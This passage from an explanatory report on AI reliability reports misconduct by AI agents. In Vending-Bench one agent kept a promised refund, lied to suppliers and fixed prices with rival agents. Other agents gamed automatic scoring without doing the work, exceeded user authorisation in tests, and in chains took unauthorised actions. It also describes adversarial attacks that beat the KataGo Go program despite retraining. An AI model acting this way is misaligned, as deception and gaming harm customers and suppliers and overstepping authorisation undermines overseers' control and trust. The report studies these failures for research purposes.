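Rare conditions also have little effect on an average. Waymo's figures imply about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.8 for human drivers. Suppose a fleet achieves 0.7 in ordinary driving but spends one mile in every 1,000 in a rare condition where it crashes 50 times as often. Its overall rate rises to only 0.73, which is still 81% below the human rate. In the rare condition, though, it has 35 injury crashes per million miles, about nine times the human rate if human drivers do no worse there than usual.

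The failures also happen together. Human drivers make different mistakes at a dark traffic light, and most of them get through. Waymo's cars share their software, so they are prone to common-cause failure, as when three of them entered the same closure. This matters even if the total number of failures is small, because a city can deal with one stalled car a day for a year more easily than with 365 in one evening.

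The right measure of exposure to failures like these is the number of blackouts, not miles driven, because all the cars in a blackout are part of a single trial. If a fleet got through five large blackouts without trouble, the chance of trouble in each one could still be as high as 45%, since a fleet with that risk would get through all five about 5% of the time, or (1 − 0.45)⁵. Waymo's 271 million miles are therefore good evidence about ordinary city driving but provide hardly any about the next event that affects a whole city at once.

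### What geofences and remote staff can do

Driverless taxi companies reduce these risks partly by using a geofence, a software boundary that the car may not cross on its own. Waymo can map and test the streets inside it first, and can leave out roads that its cars handle badly. Before the ban, it allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The geofence also made it easier for Waymo to keep operating during the ban. It stopped using freeways but continued to drive in the cities, where Fortune reports that it gives more than half a million rides a week.

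Geofencing is a safety measure, but it also limits what the crash record can prove. Waymo's average comes from roads the company chose, and it may not hold elsewhere. Conditions can also change inside the geofence, as they did when the San Francisco blackout hit streets that Waymo's cars had driven for years.

Remote staff help with situations the software flags as difficult. They usually answer a query or suggest a route, and the car still drives itself. One person can look after many cars as long as the cars need help at different times. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, each of which sends a request once every 100 minutes, and 20 staff who take a minute to answer each one. The staff receive ten requests a minute and can handle 20. If a blackout causes 600 cars to send requests at almost the same moment, the last one waits half an hour. A firm with thousands of AI agents and a few clerks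 to approve unusual payments would have the same problem if a bank redesigned its website and many agents needed a clerk at once.

Waymo responded to the blackout by giving its cars more information about power cuts, so they could cross dark junctions with less help. That shortens the queue of requests to remote staff, but it also removes a human check from some decisions. Remote staff can also do little when the software is wrong but flags no uncertainty. Cruise's car, for example, pulled over with a woman underneath it without waiting for advice.

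## Controlled tests on unfamiliar and unexpected inputs

Crash statistics and hospital records can show how often a deployed model fails, but many things change at once in real use, so it is hard to tell what caused a failure. Controlled tests can isolate a single cause, such as the hospital an X-ray came from or a sentence in a maths problem. Researchers can also test inputs that ordinary users would almost never produce.

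### Why a model can pass its tests and fail elsewhere

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, which they set aside at random from the data they collected for training. The held-out data therefore has the same quirks as the training data. If nearly every photograph of a cow in the collection also shows grass, a model can learn to recognise grass and still label the held-out cows correctly. It then fails on a photograph of a cow on a beach. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer. The Epic sepsis model did something similar when it used doctors' antibiotic orders to predict sepsis.

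In a 2018 study, John Zech and colleagues trained a model to detect pneumonia using chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where only 1.2% did. By the same measure as in the sepsis studies, the model ranked patients correctly 93% of the time on held-out X-rays from those two institutions, but 82% of the time on X-rays from Indiana University.

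A program could score about 86%, not far below 93%, without using any information about the lungs. Hospitals mark their X-rays differently, for instance with metal tokens that show left and right, and Zech and colleagues found that a model could identify the institution for more than 99.9% of the images. About 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Given one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, a program that scores every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one ranks them correctly if the first is from Mount Sinai and the second is from the NIH, which happens in 92% × 80%, or about 74%, of pairs. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same place, and guessing would rank half of those correctly, which brings the total to about 86%.

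Zech and colleagues then resampled the data so that pneumonia was equally common at both institutions, and the model did about as well in Indiana as on held-out X-rays. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one institution as at the other, the shortcut raised the model's score on held-out X-rays but did not improve its diagnoses in Indiana.

Chance also affects what a model learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies scored almost identically on ordinary held-out photographs, but their scores on pixelated photographs varied much more. A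 developer looking only at the held-out scores would have had no reason to prefer one copy to another.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

Image classifiers have long had a related weakness. An attacker can make them mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether such weaknesses disappear once a system is good enough at its task. They used KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, in which players capture stones by surrounding them.

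Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves. Wang and colleagues instead trained an opponent, called an adversary, on games against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could look up how KataGo's neural network would judge any position, but it could not see or change the numbers inside the network. The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead, by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues then blocked this strategy and trained a second adversary.

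The second adversary places a small group of stones for KataGo to surround, and then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from the outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't detect the threat. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, this estimate can stay high for many moves after KataGo's position has become hopeless.

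| Positions KataGo examined before each move | Games played | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the current one | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions. Examining 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so looking further ahead is not a practical defence.

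The adversary loses to amateurs at Go and beats KataGo only because it exploits a situation that KataGo misjudges. A Go expert on the team studied its games, learned the trick and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

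Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this latent weakness. Finding it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo had. After that, a person could exploit it without using any more computing power.

### Three attempts to fix it

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary then lost all 50 of its games against a May 2023 version of KataGo. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same version, even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

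*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more training against known attacks would protect the Go program KataGo. A version from December 2023 had received more than twice as much of this training, but still lost 65% of games to a new ring attack. When examining 512 positions per move, it also lost 91% of games to a different kind of attack, which led it to give away two stones for no benefit. After the developers added both attacks to the training, a newly trained adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo was examining 65,536 positions per move.

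For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. The final defender could beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker won 42% of games against it even when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker, trained separately with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The new program played at the level of top humans but lost 78% of its games to a ring attack.

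These defences made attacks harder. Defending against any one known attack took few resources, and Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. But each defender learned to handle the rings it had seen and remained vulnerable to rings of a slightly different size or shape. A human novice who hears about the trick can defend against all these variations.

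KataGo plays far better than any human on average, but at its worst it plays below a novice's level. That gap should have been easy to close in Go, because the rules limit what an attacker can do and the program trains against an opponent that is trying to win. However, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The result also matters less for systems that nobody has a reason to attack than for an AI agent that reads emails from strangers.

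### Irrelevant text in a question

Language models can fail on much simpler changes. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to primary-school maths problems, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. According to *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), they reported that accuracy fell by up to 65%.

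Newer models still have this weakness. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, wrote 60 graduate-level economics problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage of about 37 words, and gave them to 38 models. The passage reduced average accuracy from 59% to 46%, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Asking for a full explanation raised accuracy by about six percentage points but did not reduce the harm from the passage.

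It is less clear whether reasoning at length before answering protects models. In Akimitsu's test, the models that reasoned by default lost 11 points and those with no reasoning mode lost 14, a difference small enough to be chance. *DAGGER* (2026) reports a bigger difference on maths problems in Bengali, where distracting details lowered the scores of some standard models by up to 41 points and those of reasoning models by 14 to 20. Reasoning models usually score higher to begin with, so they may still give more right answers after the loss.

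The wrong answers were also hard to spot. In Akimitsu's test, the final answer followed from the written reasoning in 86% of responses without the irrelevant passage and 85% with it. A reviewer who checked only whether the answer followed from the reasoning would have missed most of these failures. The passage lowered scores most on problems that the models themselves had rated easy, by 18 points, compared with 6 on those they had rated hardest. Part of that gap arises because the models rarely solved the hardest problems even without the passage, so their scores had less room to fall.

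*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that distractors usually do most harm when they resemble the information a model needs, for instance by suggesting a rival rule in an analogy puzzle. Long, obviously unrelated text can also do harm. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) put a long passage of Shakespeare before olympiad maths problems. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 73.8% to 64.0%, and it wrote half as much reasoning. A passage of mathematical results and proofs had almost the same effect. Giving a model a long file of background documents with each task could therefore make it less accurate.

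### Tokens that a model has barely learned

Some inputs look normal to a person but are malformed for a model. If a token in a language model's vocabulary hardly ever appeared in training, the model may not have learned what it stands for. Researchers call these glitch tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "fortawesome", a single token. A model correctly described "fort awesome", with a space, as a library of icons, but described "fortawesome" as a game about building forts.

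Tang and colleagues tested every token in the vocabularies of ten open models. They asked each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and the models failed at least one of these tasks on 12% to 20% of tokens. Language models are known to be bad at counting letters, so their failure to repeat 7% to 10% of tokens is more telling. These percentages weight every token equally, but common tokens appear far more often in ordinary text, so most users will seldom encounter a token that causes these failures. The exceptions are firms whose product names or database fields contain one.

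Tang and colleagues first changed the rules that assemble tokens so that the text would reach the model in smaller, familiar pieces. On the open model Qwen3.8-27B, this fixed 41% of the glitch tokens but broke so many normal ones that the overall share of faulty tokens rose from 11.9% to 12.7%. Removing the fragment "rastructure", for instance, also stopped the software from assembling "Infrastructure". Tang and colleagues then wrote a program that replaces only the known glitch tokens. It fixed 85% of them on average and caused no new failures among the normal tokens. This kind of learned fault is unusually easy to repair because developers can list every token in advance, which they can't do with irrelevant sentences.

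### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, which vary the names, wording or layout but require the same skill. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% on a stricter measure, which was how often a model answered all four versions correctly four times each, with no mistakes in 16 answers.

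If the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, had made its mistakes at random, its 97.8% accuracy on a single try would have given it a perfect set of 16 answers in only

0.978¹⁶ ≈ 70%

of families. It managed 92.4%, because nearly all of its mistakes fell on a few questions that it got wrong almost every time. Trying again was therefore almost useless: its accuracy was 97.9% even when one right answer in four tries was enough. Weaker models were more erratic. Across all 18, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always missed and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

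The models usually struggled with a particular version of a question rather than with the skill it required. When one of the 12 best models made any mistakes in a family of four versions, it usually answered three of them correctly every time and made mistakes only on the other. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. Testing only the other three versions would have given a developer little warning of that failure.

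Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly because models misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects. Longer reasoning did little to help with vision problems. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score for perfect sets of answers fell by 42 points on maths and symbol problems but by only 3 on vision. This makes sense if the model misread the picture at the start, since more reasoning about a wrong count will not correct it. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one it was given, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle with a crucial detail changed. This looks like the kind of shortcut Geirhos and colleagues described.

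These figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so the selection was mostly based on older models' mistakes. Individual volunteers working without tools answered 91% of the original questions correctly, a lower score than the best models got on a single try, so "easy for people" needs some qualification. Nobody tested whether people could get 16 in a row right.

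Two other tests support the finding about vision. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), people solved 96% of a set of visual puzzles, while the best of six leading models solved 11%. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that all eight models originally tested got the same 16% of its 2,876 questions wrong in all three runs. For counting questions, the share was 62%.

### Which weaknesses have shrunk

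AI systems now handle many of the inputs that once made them fail, and the ARC-AGI puzzles show this most clearly. ARC Prize, the organisation behind them, designs each set to be manageable for people but unfamiliar to AI. The newest set, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with people, so a model can finish a game and still score badly. When the set appeared in March, the leading models scored under 1%. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize figures showing that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% in November.

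Part of the remaining shortfall came from ordinary software. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its earlier reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that both tests used the same model.

Scores on earlier sets followed the same pattern. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores on the first set stayed below 20% until 2024. On the second, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified by December 2025 scored 37.6%, and Mowshowitz quotes 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra less than a year later. Low early scores were not a lasting limit on any of the three sets. The puzzles become more familiar once developers know the format and can train on similar ones, but the speed of the improvement is still good evidence that newer models cope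 better with new rules.

Visual mistakes are also becoming less common. On the vision questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6 Astra got every answer right in 74% of families, and GPT-6.2 Astra in 90%. Anthropic's Claude Fable improved from 31% in version 5.1 to 62% in version 5.2. The low scores in *An Exam for Active Observers* come from models older than any of these, so they probably understate what current models can do.

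Sensitivity to irrelevant text has been more persistent. Two years after Mirzadeh and colleagues drew attention to it, irrelevant text still made models lose about a quarter of their correct answers in mid-2026, although on much harder problems. The most accurate model in Akimitsu's test, Qwen3.7 Max, was among the least affected, so this weakness may shrink too.

There is less reason to expect general progress to remove faults that an attacker has to search for. KataGo was superhuman before anyone found the ring attack, and further training against that attack specifically did not remove the weakness. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 are not evidence that such faults are gone, because its designers choose games to measure how well models learn new rules, rather than searching for the one game that a particular model will lose.

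## Tests that run AI agents repeatedly and for a long time

Each question in *Humanity's First Exam* calls for one answer, but an agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task. A mistake at any step can spoil the result, and some mistakes do immediate damage because the agent can move money or delete files. To find out how dependable an agent is, researchers need to run it on the same task several times and give it tasks long enough for mistakes to accumulate.

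### The same task, five times over

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on two sets of tasks. The first set was 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The second set came from τ-bench ("tau-bench"), where the agent works in customer service for an airline and has to change bookings, cancel flights and issue refunds according to the airline's rules. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

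Rabanser and colleagues had each agent do every task five times under the same conditions. They also tried five rewordings of each instruction, renamed the fields in the agent's data and changed the date formats. In another set of runs, they made the agent's tools fail with probability 0.2, for example by timing out. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded, and a separate language model checked the logs for broken rules.

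The tests measured four qualities. Consistency is how similar an agent's results, actions and costs are from run to run. Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, so an agent that drops from 60% to 45% when somebody rewords the instructions scores 0.75. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety combines how often the agent breaks rules with how much harm the violations could do.

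By the (2p − 1)² formula for consistent results, an agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores

(2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36

Somebody who relies on an agent every day cares whether it succeeds every time. An agent with an 80% success rate has about a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

Using only five runs also makes erratic agents score a little better than they should. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0 but will average 0.2 over five runs, because chance rarely produces equal numbers of successes and failures, and five runs can't split evenly at all.

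### Better calibrated, but still erratic

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended.

Consistency remained low even for the newest models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and their computing use varied widely between runs. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more. The scoring may also explain part of this result, since a weak model that fails a task all five times gets a perfect score for consistency.

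The agents handled tool failures well, usually by trying again, but some did noticeably worse when the instruction was reworded. An engineer used to ordinary software would expect the reverse, because such software tends to handle errors poorly and never receives reworded instructions. Tool failures are probably common in agents' training data, though Rabanser and colleagues do not test this.

Calibration improved a lot. A well-calibrated agent is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. But an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, and its users still can't tell which 30% to check. Rabanser and colleagues also measured how often an agent was more confident about a success than about a failure. By this measure, recent models improved on τ-bench, but they did not improve noticeably on GAIA, and some of the newest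 got worse.

Recent models also broke far fewer rules on τ-bench. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. Severe violations were rare, but the test was too small to show how rare. By the 3/n rule, a model with no severe violations in all 130 runs could still commit them in up to 2.3% of runs. If the model behaves the same way each time it repeats a task, the test has only 26 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 12%.

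### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with perfect accuracy is also perfectly consistent. But they argue that making agents more capable is not enough to make them reliable, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder tests as the old ones become easy. In the meantime, two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how safe they are to use. For example, if one always fails on the same tasks, its owner can learn to keep those tasks away from it.

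The objection has some mathematical support. An agent with overall accuracy a must score at least (2a − 1)² for consistency. This minimum is 0.16 at 70% accuracy, but 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. As an agent approaches a perfect score on a set of tasks, its results must become consistent. GPT-6.2 Astra's few mistakes on *Humanity's First Exam* fit this pattern, since they mostly fell on the same questions each time.

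High accuracy on old tasks doesn't show that an agent will be reliable in use, because people give better agents harder work. It also doesn't measure how serious the remaining failures are. An agent that succeeds on 99% of a million tasks a day still fails 10,000 times a day, and whether its owner can accept that depends on what those failures do and whether anyone notices them.

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on only two sets of tasks, with one harness for each. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the best available. Their results are good evidence that reliability lagged behind capability up to mid-2026, but weaker evidence about agents released that autumn.

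### How mistakes add up over a long task

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a simple model of how success depends on the length of a task. Suppose that a task consists of many steps, that any of them could end the attempt, and that the risk is the same for each minute of work. An agent's success rate then falls the way a radioactive sample decays. If it succeeds half the time on tasks of length T, its chance of success on a task of length t is

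S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

Ord measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, because agents usually work faster and their speed varies with the setup. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives the length of the longest task on which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, t = T × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32T. For 99% success, the length is 0.0145T. If an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, it succeeds 80% of the time on 13-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of 35 minutes or less.

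METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures these lengths directly. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task on which the model should succeed half the time. To calculate the horizon, METR pays experts to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs the model six times on each task, and fits a curve of the model's success against the time the experts needed. It also publishes 80% horizons.

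*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Given that 50% horizon, Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. GPT-5 was therefore less reliable on short tasks than the model predicts.

Ord gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, cites an analysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton, who used a curve with one extra parameter, k:

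S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)ᵏ)

When k is 1, this is the old model. When k is below 1, the failure rate appears to fall as the task goes on. A curve with an extra parameter always fits better, so Ord did not treat the closer fit as decisive. He found it more convincing that k was below 1 for every model, by more than chance would explain. For most models k was near 0.6, and for people it was about 0.37. If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would therefore succeed more often on very long tasks.

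The lower value of k makes a large difference to the reliability that a business might require. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the two versions give these lengths:

| Success rate required | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

Even these figures depend on the choice of curve. METR uses a different one, which fits its data slightly better, and Ord reports that the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the curve with k as under METR's. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result, since a single unfair failure in a hundred tasks would lower a perfect agent's score to 99%.

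### Recovery, and the mix of easy and hard tasks

In the half-life model, one mistake ends the attempt, but an agent that writes a faulty function can run a test, see the error and fix it. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step. If any mistake ends the attempt, the agent succeeds 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, it succeeds 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰).

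Repairs like these lower the failure rate without changing the shape of the curve, but starting again changes the shape too. Suppose the agent can always tell whether it has succeeded and has time for three attempts. On tasks where a single attempt works half the time, it succeeds 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the time. Its 80% horizon is more than half as long as its 50% horizon, compared with a third under the half-life model. Recovery can therefore greatly improve an agent's reliability on short tasks if the agent notices its mistakes. On GAIA, Rabanser and colleagues found little progress in agents' ability to do so.

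GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 18% of its 50% horizon, so something must have outweighed any such benefit. The most likely explanation is that some tasks are much harder for an agent than others of the same length. METR looked at tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours and found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only on the tasks with mixed results, where the errors are at least partly random. This pattern would get a fairly high consistency score, between about 0.67 and 0.81, under Rabanser and colleagues' formula.

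A mix of easy and hard tasks can also make agents seem less likely to fail the longer they work. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 hours on easy tasks and 1 hour on hard ones, and half of the tasks of each length are hard. Its average success rate is 72% on one-hour tasks, 29% on eight-hour tasks and 27% on nine-hour tasks. Judging by these averages alone, the agent seems to have a 28% chance of failing in the first hour and only a 7% chance of failing in the ninth, if it gets that far, even though its failure rate is constant on every task. This happens because the agent almost never finishes a long hard task, so nearly all of its successes at that length are on easy ones.

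*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this point. A curve of success against task length, however precisely measured, cannot rule out a failure rate that rises during each task. Ord mentioned the same complication in a 2025 footnote.

Repeated runs can test whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, running a task four times carries the same risk as running a task four times as long once. An agent's horizon for succeeding four times in a row should then be a quarter of its ordinary horizon. Zhao uses results from Merlet Echavarría, who found that in METR's data it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. In Zhao's model, this implies that the failure rate rises as the task goes on, the opposite of Ord's conclusion.

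This inference assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task, an assumption Zhao tested. In four experiments on two open reasoning models, Zhao compared accuracy on the same first steps in a task and in a version with twice as many steps. Accuracy was lower in the longer version every time. The largest part of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists that the models had to read in the prompt, which for one model added just 144 tokens. A long task can therefore be harder from the first step, so developers cannot tell from final results alone whether an agent got worse along the way. To find out, they have to check its work at fixed points during the task.

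### Work tasks and test tasks

METR's time horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because there were few tasks the model couldn't do. METR (2026) had expanded its collection to 228 tasks that January, but only 31 of them took eight hours or more. It later warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

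METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, used longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. If the ratio of GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon to its 50% horizon is the same as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon is about seven hours.

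METR expects horizons for higher reliability to grow at a similar rate. If so, and if the failure rate is constant, agents would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about 22 months after they reach 50%, because the 99% horizon is about six doublings behind the 50% horizon. With k = 0.6, it is ten doublings behind, or about three years at the current pace. Agents could therefore go through a long period when they can often do a job but can't yet do it dependably.

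The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's estimates to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. An 80% horizon in that range, like GPT-5's, is hard to estimate precisely because a small change in the success rate would change it a lot.

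Some of the recorded successes are also false. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, on METR's tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparently successful runs to be illegitimate, meaning that the agent satisfied the automatic scoring without doing the job properly. METR looks for these runs and rescores them, but a customer who relies on an automatic check would count them as successes.

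Agents do much worse on the work that AI companies give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) draws on tasks that the company's researchers delegated to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives a success rate of 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The investor Ramez Naam used these data and similar figures from Google to estimate 80% horizons, which Faisal puts at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

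Naam's comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Naam discusses the objection that some tasks in real work may be impossible. If one task in ten were impossible, an agent would need to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which it might manage only on very short tasks. The 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks also gives a much better impression than the 16-minute horizon, although both describe agents at the same company.

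But there are good reasons to expect a real gap. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and clear criteria for success, and METR acknowledges that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. In its November update, METR asked models to design tests that its own researchers could use. Faisal reports that no model met the standard, although Claude Opus 5.5 came close and every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch AI, a research institute, gave six models tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included the two models that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

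### Running a business for months

Some researchers test persistence directly by having an agent run a simulated business. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs gave each agent $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent had to find suppliers, order goods by email, stock the machine and set prices. Each task is easy, but a run could last months of simulated time and use more than 20 million tokens.

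Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. In its worst run, it sold nothing and ended with less than it started with. Every model had runs that went wrong like this. Typically the agent misread a delivery date or forgot an order, then kept acting on the mistake instead of checking it.

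In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to stock goods that had not arrived yet, decided the business had failed and declared it closed. When the simulation kept charging the $2 daily fee, the agent treated the charge as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. A single check of the inventory would have corrected the original mistake. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and the point at which the agent's memory filled up, so a larger memory would not necessarily have prevented them.

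Later models became much better at staying on task. Andon Labs made a harder second version of the simulation, in which suppliers could cheat and each run covered a simulated year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned its $500 into an average of about $8,000. It also promised a customer a refund and kept the money, lied to suppliers to get lower prices, and arranged with competing agents to fix prices. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Judged only by profit, it was a great improvement on the agent that tried to contact the FBI, but a real business could be taken to court for this behaviour.

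OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The longer the model kept working on a difficult problem, the more chances it had to do something unwanted, and staff saw new kinds of failure that OpenAI's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures and began to monitor whole runs as well as single actions.

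When it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported results from a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond what its user authorised. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a large improvement on a known problem, but weaker evidence about problems OpenAI has not yet met, because the company designed the test in response to a particular incident. KataGo's developers also fixed the attack they knew about, but the program still lost to variations of it.

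Dividing a long task among several agents creates new risks. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents passed work down a chain of command. In some of these hierarchies, longer chains led to more unauthorised actions, even when the agents completed more of the work.

### Obstacles that agents leave out

An agent that can't finish a task can still be useful if it reports what stopped it. The user can then supply a missing file or do the job some other way, so the failure does little harm. Pan and colleagues even count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that it lacks the information to answer and hands the problem to a person.

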